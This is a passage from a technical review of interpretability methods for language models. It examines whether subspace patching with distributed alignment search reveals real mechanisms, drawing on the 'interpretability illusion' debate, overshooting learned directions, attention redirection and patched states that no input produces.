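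A rank-one edit can therefore detect the subject from activations that previously had no effect on the layer's output, and write a vector that produces the new answer. This requires only some trace of the subject in the layer's neurons. It would explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits work in layers where causal tracing finds little. The layers with the close match come after the tracing peak around layer 17, and those later layers are where this explanation is most needed.

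Makelov and colleagues treat ROME's use of a dormant pathway as a reason not to infer that the layer had stored the fact. They don't count it as a fault in ROME, because an edit is supposed to change the model. They judged the match mainly by the new answer's probability, and note that a fuller test would also check related facts that should change.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In their view, "These are simply discoveries about distributed representations." Their strongest arguments concern the toy network.

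Real inputs to that network produce only states of the form $(x, 0, x)$, which lie along the direction $(1, 0, 1)$. The disconnected unit $h_1$ accounts for half of this direction's squared length. Nothing prevents a layer from using directions that don't affect the next step, so a faithful representation will usually have a disconnected part, and finding one doesn't mean that anything is wrong.

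They then apply the nullspace test to $h_3$, the unit that supposedly carries the signal. The direction $(0, 0, 1)$ splits into a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a connected part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching $h_3$ from a run on 5 into a run on 1 gives 5, but patching along the connected part gives only 1.8, so the real direction counts as an illusion by this test.

The 1.8 result depends on leaving the connected part at its length of 0.45. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length 1, and say this would make the apparent illusion even larger. In fact, the rescaled direction is $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, and patching along it restores the full output of 5. But the output depends on only one direction of the hidden state, so the connected part of $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ rescales to the same vector and also gives 5. Without rescaling, the supposedly illusory direction gives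 2.6, more than the real direction's 1.8. The nullspace test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in the example built to explain it. It is more informative in GPT-2 small, where the output of $W$ depends on 768 directions.

The most serious objection is that the labels depend on the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues show this in their own appendix, by describing the same hidden layer with three other perpendicular directions:

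| Direction | Value for input $x$ | Output weight | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | $0.71x$ | 1.41 | Carries the signal |
| $(-1, 1, -2)/\sqrt{6}$ | $-1.22x$ | 0 | Disconnected |
| $(-1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$ | 0 | 1.73 | Dormant |

The network computes exactly what it did before, but the "illusory" direction now carries the signal. The old $h_3$ is a mixture of the new disconnected and dormant directions, so patching it now looks like the illusory patch. We also can't prefer $h_3$ on the grounds that its patch leaves the network in a natural state, because that patch gave (1, 0, 3), which no input produces either.

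Wu and colleagues use a similar rotation to write the network as $x - x + x$. On this reading, the layer holds several copies of the input, two of which cancel, and a patch along one of the cancelling copies exposes that copy. In their view, more than one high-level account fits this network, which their framework allows.

### How much a patch has to achieve

In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question whether DAS found anything in MLP 8. They judge a subspace by interchange accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives the answer that the proposed algorithm predicts. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score means that every intervention has the same effect in the network and in the algorithm. The direction in MLP 8 scores 4.2%, compared with about 85% in Wu and colleagues' own study of the language model Alpaca. They interpret 4.2% as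 a failure to find any structure.

Makelov and colleagues add that the share of the logit difference a patch removes can be misleading. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half the logit difference but changes nothing that matters. This is a fair warning about ratios, but the example doesn't match the experiment, where the average logit difference was about 3.3. Removing 46.7% of that takes away roughly 1.5 and cuts the odds in favour of the right name by a factor of four or five. They also point out that four heads write the position signal and three main heads read it, so a patch on a single component will rarely flip the answer.

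When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on GPT-2 small themselves, they got similar results. Interchange accuracy was 11% in the residual stream entering layer 8, 48% in that layer's attention output, 4% in its MLP neurons, and about 70% in the stream after the layer, so attention supplies most of the signal. No single head in layer 8 scored above 0%, but in a joint search over all the heads, leaving out heads 6 and 10, the layer's two S-Inhibition heads, lowered accuracy the most. A component can therefore have low accuracy on its own and still play a real role in the circuit, which weakens the inference from 4.2% to "no structure".

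Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual experiment is more damaging. Each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so DAS only had to find a direction that produced the other prompt's answer. They suspect that many directions could do this and that none would work for other facts. They would train on many examples and test on new ones. The 2023 preprint of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, the original DAS paper, contains a related caution about good scores. A subspace that seemed to represent perfectly whether one word entails another turned out to consist of representations of the words themselves.

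The problem with single pairs doesn't affect the IOI result, which Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and templates. It also doesn't affect part of the factual result, that patching a direction can change the answer where replacing the whole layer's neurons does not. A successful optimised patch is therefore poor evidence that the layer holds the fact.

### Which units count

Makelov and colleagues had already answered the argument about rotation before the reply appeared. In the toy network, all three units belong to one layer, so there is no reason to prefer one set of axes. In GPT-2 small, the signal that the S-Inhibition heads write to the residual stream plays the role of $h_3$, while the disconnected and dormant directions are among the neurons of MLP 8. Swapping these roles would mix the outputs of attention heads with the neurons of an MLP. They argue against this because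 heads and MLPs tend to serve different functions. Heads dominate in tasks that manipulate the text of the prompt, such as IOI, and MLPs dominate in recalling facts.

They accept that MLP 8 might contain two signals about name order that cancel, which would also explain why replacing the whole layer does so little. Components do sometimes cancel each other's effects, as with the Negative Name Movers. But they think strong signals are unlikely to cancel almost exactly very often, and it would be surprising if every MLP between two communicating components took part in the task in this way. Wu and colleagues don't discuss the random-weights control, which is the best evidence on this point.

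The two groups overlap, since Atticus Geiger co-wrote the DAS paper, the reply, and the shorter conference version in which Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) still call the effect an illusion. Both groups find the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8 and agree that DAS can locate it there. They disagree about what a successful patch in MLP 8 would mean. Makelov and colleagues think an explanation should follow the pathways the model uses on ordinary prompts, with heads and MLPs as its units. Wu and colleagues argue that a network's response to an intervention is a fact about its causal structure, and that linear algebra gives no preferred axes for describing it. More patching can't settle this, because they disagree about what counts as a correct explanation, and Makelov and colleagues admit they have no definition of one.

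*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by choosing subspaces without looking at the output. It divides the residual stream into subspaces that share as little information as possible before patching any of them. It argues that this rules out illusory directions, because the value along an illusory direction depends strongly on the values along the unpatched directions. In the toy network, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ would indeed fail this criterion. However, $h_3$ would fail too, because it always has the same value as $h_1$. The method would select $(1,0,1)/\sqrt{2}$, the only direction along which the hidden state ever varies.

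## Learned subspaces that move the output further than the whole state

Replacing only the direction that DAS learned in GPT-2 small's residual stream removed 140.7% of the logit difference, while replacing the whole state removed 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that replacing a learned direction often has a larger effect than replacing the whole state. They concluded that the extra effect comes mostly from training the direction rather than from the network.

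In one published example, Tigges and colleagues used DAS in 2024 to train a sentiment direction that scored 109.8% in Pythia-1.4b. Their code patched the direction at every position of a layer. Replacing the whole state at every position gives exactly 100%, because later layers compute only from those states. The excess over 100% is uncertain because the score comes from fewer than 30 prompts and from the best of 24 layers. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code and got 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85.0% to 137.4%. In six other models, the range either included 100% or was entirely below it.

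The pattern is clearer in CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks. DAS typically scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching at each of nine model sizes. The released code reads the wrong tokens on 19 of the tasks, so Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected it and reran those tasks at five sizes. DAS still scored about 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as the whole state. Linear probes and differences between class averages, which don't use the patched output, scored 0.96 to 1.00 times as high as the whole state.

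### Why a part can exceed the whole

Let $\Delta$ be the clean state minus the corrupted state at one position, and let $w$ be the gradient of the logit difference there. As in attribution patching, replacing the whole state changes the output by about $w \cdot \Delta$. (Tanyel and Ayvaz take the gradient halfway between the two states, which cancels the second-order error of this estimate.) A patch along a unit vector $d$ moves the state by $(d \cdot \Delta)\,d$, so its effect is

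$$e(d) \approx (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

For a full set of perpendicular directions $d_1, \dots, d_D$, these effects add up to the effect of the whole state:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{D} (w \cdot d_j)(d_j \cdot \Delta) = w \cdot \Delta$$

To this approximation, one part exceeds the whole exactly when the other parts together move the output back.

Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example. The clean and corrupted states differ by $\Delta = (1, 0)$, and the gradient is $w = (1, 1)$, so the output depends on both coordinates but the states differ only in the first.

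| Patch | Change in state | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Along (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Along (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Along (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The third patch has the largest effect any single direction can have, and it does this by moving the second coordinate, which is the same for both inputs. The fourth patch covers the perpendicular remainder. The model has no mechanism here that opposes the answer, and the fourth patch's effect is negative only because it moves the second coordinate back.

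For one pair of prompts, the best direction lies halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$. If the angle between them is $\theta$, its effect as a multiple of the whole state's is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

The best direction moves the output 1.207 times as far as the whole state at 45 degrees, 1.5 times as far at 60 and about 3.4 times as far at 80. At 90 degrees, the whole state has no effect, but the best direction still moves the output because it mixes a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

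The same formula holds exactly for the three-unit network from the previous section because that network is linear. There $\Delta = (2, 0, 2)$ and $w = (0, 2, 1)$, and the angle between them is about 72 degrees. Patching along the disputed direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the output by 2, the same as patching the whole state. Patching along the best direction changes it by 4.16, so the network would output 5.16, compared with 3 in the clean run.

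A learned direction usually has to work for many pairs of prompts. Its average effect across them is $d^\top M d$, where $M$ is the symmetric part of the average of $w\Delta^\top$. This effect can range from the smallest eigenvalue of $M$ to the largest, while the whole state's effect is the sum of all the eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue can also be smaller than this sum, for example when two pairs need changes along different axes and no single direction can make both changes in full.

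An excess can also have a legitimate cause. If a state holds two real signals in separate coordinates that push the output in opposite directions, like the two heads in the earlier overshoot example, replacing only the stronger signal moves the output further than replacing the whole state. The formula doesn't distinguish this case from the two-dimensional example, so attributing an excess to training requires further evidence.

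### Changing only the training objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested the readout (the last layer's output at the last position), where patching the whole state produces exactly the total effect, $T$. They trained single directions in fourteen models, from 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on 90 tasks that included IOI, grammar, sentiment and factual recall, which gave 1,168 usable model-task pairs.

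DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, here the negative log of the probability that the patched model gives the clean answer. This loss keeps falling until the probability reaches 1, so training can still favour a larger effect after the direction's effect has passed $T$. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared cross-entropy with two objectives with a definite target, training each from the same initial directions.

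| Objective | Where the learned effect landed |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the clean answer | Medians of 1.64 to 3.00 times $T$ across models |
| Squared error from each pair's total effect | Median distance of 3.0% from $T$ |
| Match to the clean run's next-token probabilities | Medians of 0.91 to 1.06 times $T$ across models |

The last objective comes from Bao and colleagues (2026), who developed it for steering models. They argue that increasing the probability of an answer encourages overfitting, so they instead minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Training with this objective gives results near $T$ on average, but individual results ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 times $T$. The objective rewards matching the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which doesn't always give the right difference between two of them.

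The theory also predicted the size of the possible excess before any training. In tasks with only two possible answers, the angle between the average change in the state and the direction that the output reads had a median of 79.7 degrees. The formula turns this into a maximum of about 3.3 times $T$. For each task, the angle predicted the largest effect that a search could find to within a median of 2.1–5.6%, depending on the model. (These figures leave out Gemma-2-9B, which squashes its final logits and fits the linear approximation less well.)

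Directions learned with cross-entropy exceeded $T$ in 1,096 of the 1,124 combinations where the search had found a direction that clearly could do so. Of the 28 exceptions, 27 came from grammatical tasks in which the corrupted prompt's answer, "ever", already had a probability below 1%. Making such an answer even less likely barely lowers cross-entropy, while the logit difference still changes with every further drop in the answer's logit. The number of dimensions can also be a limit. In IOI with twenty different names, one direction couldn't work for so many pairs of names and stayed far below $T$, but 16-dimensional subspaces reached 1.13 to 1.60 times $T$.

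The excess might instead come from a second real signal. For example, CausalGym's agreement prompts change "senators" to "minister", which alters both the noun and its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore made pairs that changed only the number. Cross-entropy still exceeded $T$ in all 84 combinations, with medians of 1.20 to 2.14. This rules out the change of noun as the explanation, though other features of plurals could still contribute.

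Testing on new examples, as Wu and colleagues recommend, doesn't remove the excess either. For IOI with two names, directions trained on ten sentence templates exceeded $T$ on five new ones in all 13 combinations tested. Testing on new examples rules out effects specific to the training prompts, but it doesn't rule out a direction that overshoots on every prompt. The excess often disappeared on prompts with a different grammatical construction, mostly because no direction clearly exceeded $T$ there.

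Many benchmarks can't detect when a learned subspace moves the output further than the whole state, because they count correct answers. If patching the whole state already gives the right answer on every prompt, patching a direction with three times the effect gets the same perfect score. Mueller and colleagues rank DAS first for finding causal variables, but that part of their benchmark mostly uses accuracy.

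### Most sites inside the network show an excess

Tanyel and Ayvaz also mapped six small models, with up to a billion parameters, on 78 tasks. They divided each sentence into regions and patched the last token of each region at every second layer, calling each combination of region and layer a cell. The change in the prompt could affect 18,221 cells. At 16,489 of these, DAS trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state, with a median excess of 0.14 times $T$.

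Most cells are partial cuts, so patching one alone can understate its role. A state might matter only when another position is also clean, like one input of an AND gate. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore measured the effect of the whole state in its "best context". They took either its effect alone or the effect it adds when one other region of the same layer is also patched, whichever was larger on the training prompts. DAS still did significantly better at 15,998 cells.

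At 4,300 cells, DAS moved the output even though the whole state had no significant positive effect in its best context. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04$T$ and 90% below 0.43$T$.

Two signals might cancel within such a cell, as the Makelov group allowed for MLP 8. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that the rest of the network receives only the signals' combined effect, which whole-state patching measures. Their reply is a good reason not to say that the cell as a whole contributes to the answer on these prompts, but it doesn't show that the cell lacks the two signals.

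The choice of objective again accounts for much of the excess. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the whole state's effect at the same cell, the results stayed close to that effect. Training them to produce the total effect $T$ didn't work inside the network, because most cells normally supply only part of it. Directions trained that way had an effect at 4,354 cells where the whole state had none, and directions trained with Bao and colleagues' objective had one at 3,720 such cells. Both objectives train directions to reproduce the output of the full clean run, regardless of how much the patched cell contributes to it.

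### How a patch can redirect attention

Much of the excess inside the network comes from changes in where later tokens attend. Suppose the last token gives a certain position 1% of its attention. The attention score for that position would have to rise by about 4.6 to bring this to 50%. Let $a$ be the gradient of the score with respect to the state there. The same approximation gives

$$\text{whole state: } a \cdot \Delta \qquad\qquad \text{best direction: } \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a \cdot \Delta + \lVert a\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\right)$$

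If the difference between the two inputs doesn't change the head's attention score, $a \cdot \Delta = 0$ and patching the whole state leaves the attention at 1%. But if $\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert = 10$, patching only the best direction raises the score by 5 and the attention to 60%. The last token then copies far more from that position than in either ordinary run.

To measure how much the patches' effects depend on changes in later attention, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the patches while holding all later attention weights at their values from the corrupted run. Across all cells, this removed 58% of the amount by which DAS's effect exceeded that of the whole-state patch at the same cell, while the whole-state patch kept 90% of its effect. At the 4,300 cells where only DAS had an effect, freezing attention removed 75% of it. The share removed varied by task and was much smaller for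 subject–verb agreement than for words like "ever" that depend on an earlier negative.

### The route test

Tanyel and Ayvaz turned these comparisons into a test for any learned direction at any cell. It works as follows:

1. Patch along the direction and measure its effect, $e$.
2. On the training prompts, find the whole state's best context, either the cell alone or the cell with one other region of the same layer.
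3. On the test prompts, measure the whole state's effect in that context, $G^*$. If the context includes another region, subtract the effect of patching that region alone.
4. Patch along the direction again with later attention frozen.
5. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling the test prompts, keeping each pair together with its reverse.
6. If $G^*$ is clearly above zero, report $e/G^*$. A ratio clearly above 1 is an excess.
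7. If $G^*$ is not clearly above zero, but both $e$ and $e - G^*$ are, call the cell "off-route" for this direction. Otherwise the test gives no evidence that the network uses the cell.

Once the context is known, this takes at most five patched runs per test pair. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, with effects given as multiples of $T$. The first five rows come from a review that reads "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it." The last row comes from a sentence about a doctor that ends "I felt very".

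| Cell | $e$ | $G^*$ | $e$, attention frozen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Below the whole state |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 | About equal |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 | Excess, mostly through attention |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | Excess, none through attention |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | 0.006 | Off-route, mostly through attention |
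| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | 0.43 | Off-route, little through attention |

A map of DAS effects alone would make "cherished" at layer 10 look like the most important of the review's four cells before the readout, but patching the whole state there produces only about a tenth of the total effect. At the readout, no attention layers remain, so freezing attention can't matter, and the subspace's larger effect relative to the whole state comes entirely from the geometry of the state.

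Because the test compares only effect sizes, a ratio near 1 doesn't show that a direction carries the model's own signal. In the three-unit network, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ has the same effect as the whole state, so its ratio is 1 even though it works through the dormant unit. A ratio below 1 isn't evidence against a direction either, since $G^*$ may include a contribution from a second region that the direction's effect lacks.

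The best context also misses effects that need three or more regions, or the earlier tokens of a region, so some off-route cells may have a normal role that the test can't detect. The linear theory is only a rough guide inside the network, where DAS exceeded the maximum the theory predicted at 4,894 cells, mostly through attention. All the models were base models. The maps tested only single directions, in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on three grammatical tasks where the results looked similar.

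### Is the residual stream still the safer place to look?

Makelov and colleagues recommended searching the residual stream rather than MLP neurons. All the maps use the residual stream and still contain 4,300 off-route cells, so this choice alone isn't enough protection. A patch to the residual stream can still change how later heads attend to the patched position.

The direction they endorsed after layer 8 is better supported than this might suggest. Its effect is only 1.14 times that of patching the whole state, which has a large effect at that site, whereas replacing all of MLP 8 did not lower the logit difference. The evidence from the heads that write to and read from the direction also doesn't depend on the size of its effect. The residual stream is still a sensible place to search, provided that patching the whole state there has a substantial effect.

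### Patched states that no input produces

The patch in the two-dimensional example leaves the model in a state that neither input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* examines when this matters. Such states are hard to avoid. If a model's ordinary states fill a disc of radius $r$, combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc. The paper proves that for every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates being swapped, some swap gives a state outside the shape. It also measures the problem in three common methods, including a version of DAS.

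The paper calls a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the claim under test. For example, the unusual part of the state may have no effect on later layers, or the patch may change only a coordinate's size when later layers respond only to its sign. A harmful divergence activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive.

The paper's example is a small network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of its three hidden units is above zero. The patch adds the average difference between the two classes to a class B state.

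| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first input, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second input, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches turn B into A, but the first does so through unit 3, which no ordinary input activates, and we can't see this from the output alone.

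As a safeguard, the paper suggests moving the patched state to the nearest mixture of ordinary class A states. Here this removes the effect of the first patch, and the paper takes this as confirmation that the effect came from the divergence. But it would also remove the effect of the second patch, which uses only unit 1, as the first class A input does. In both cases the nearest mixture is the midpoint of the two class A states, which the network doesn't assign to class A. Checking which units become active separates the two patches correctly.

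Some harmful effects appear only in other contexts. The paper extends the network with a third answer, C, and a context value that supports it. After the first patch, C becomes the top answer once this value exceeds 0.75, compared with 1.25 without the patch. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss this effect.

As a preventive measure, the paper also adds a penalty to DAS when patched states stray from the average of ordinary states with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. In a small artificial task, directions trained with the penalty alone transferred better to unfamiliar classes. The paper warns that smaller divergences can still activate hidden pathways. A DAS patch along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the two states, so an off-route effect doesn't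 require an unusually large change.

### Alignment maps without limits

DAS only rotates the activations before it swaps coordinates. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any reversible function is allowed instead, then under fairly weak conditions such a function can match any network to any algorithm for the task the network solves. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different states, and that some state at each layer can produce each possible output. The function can then act as a lookup table that identifies the inputs from their states and supplies a state that produces the answer the algorithm requires.

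They tested this on IOI in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using a neural network as the reversible function. The proposed algorithm had one variable, whether the name order was ABAB or ABBA. After patching, models of every size with random weights gave the algorithm's predicted answer 100% of the time. The function could also match the algorithm to the two smallest models after full training, even though they never learn IOI. The match was less accurate than when their weights were random.

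Rotations were more informative, since their accuracy in the 410-million-parameter model roughly followed the model's own ability as training progressed. But Sutter and colleagues found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the unpatched model, and they suggest that a rotation may partly learn the task itself. Tanyel and Ayvaz's results offer a more specific explanation, because patching a single direction can move the output further than patching the whole state, even without a nonlinear function.

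The two problems need different controls. When Sutter and colleagues tested the reversible function on names absent from its training data, its accuracy collapsed, as a lookup table's would. The excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz found persisted on new IOI templates, so detecting it requires patching the whole state at the same site for comparison.
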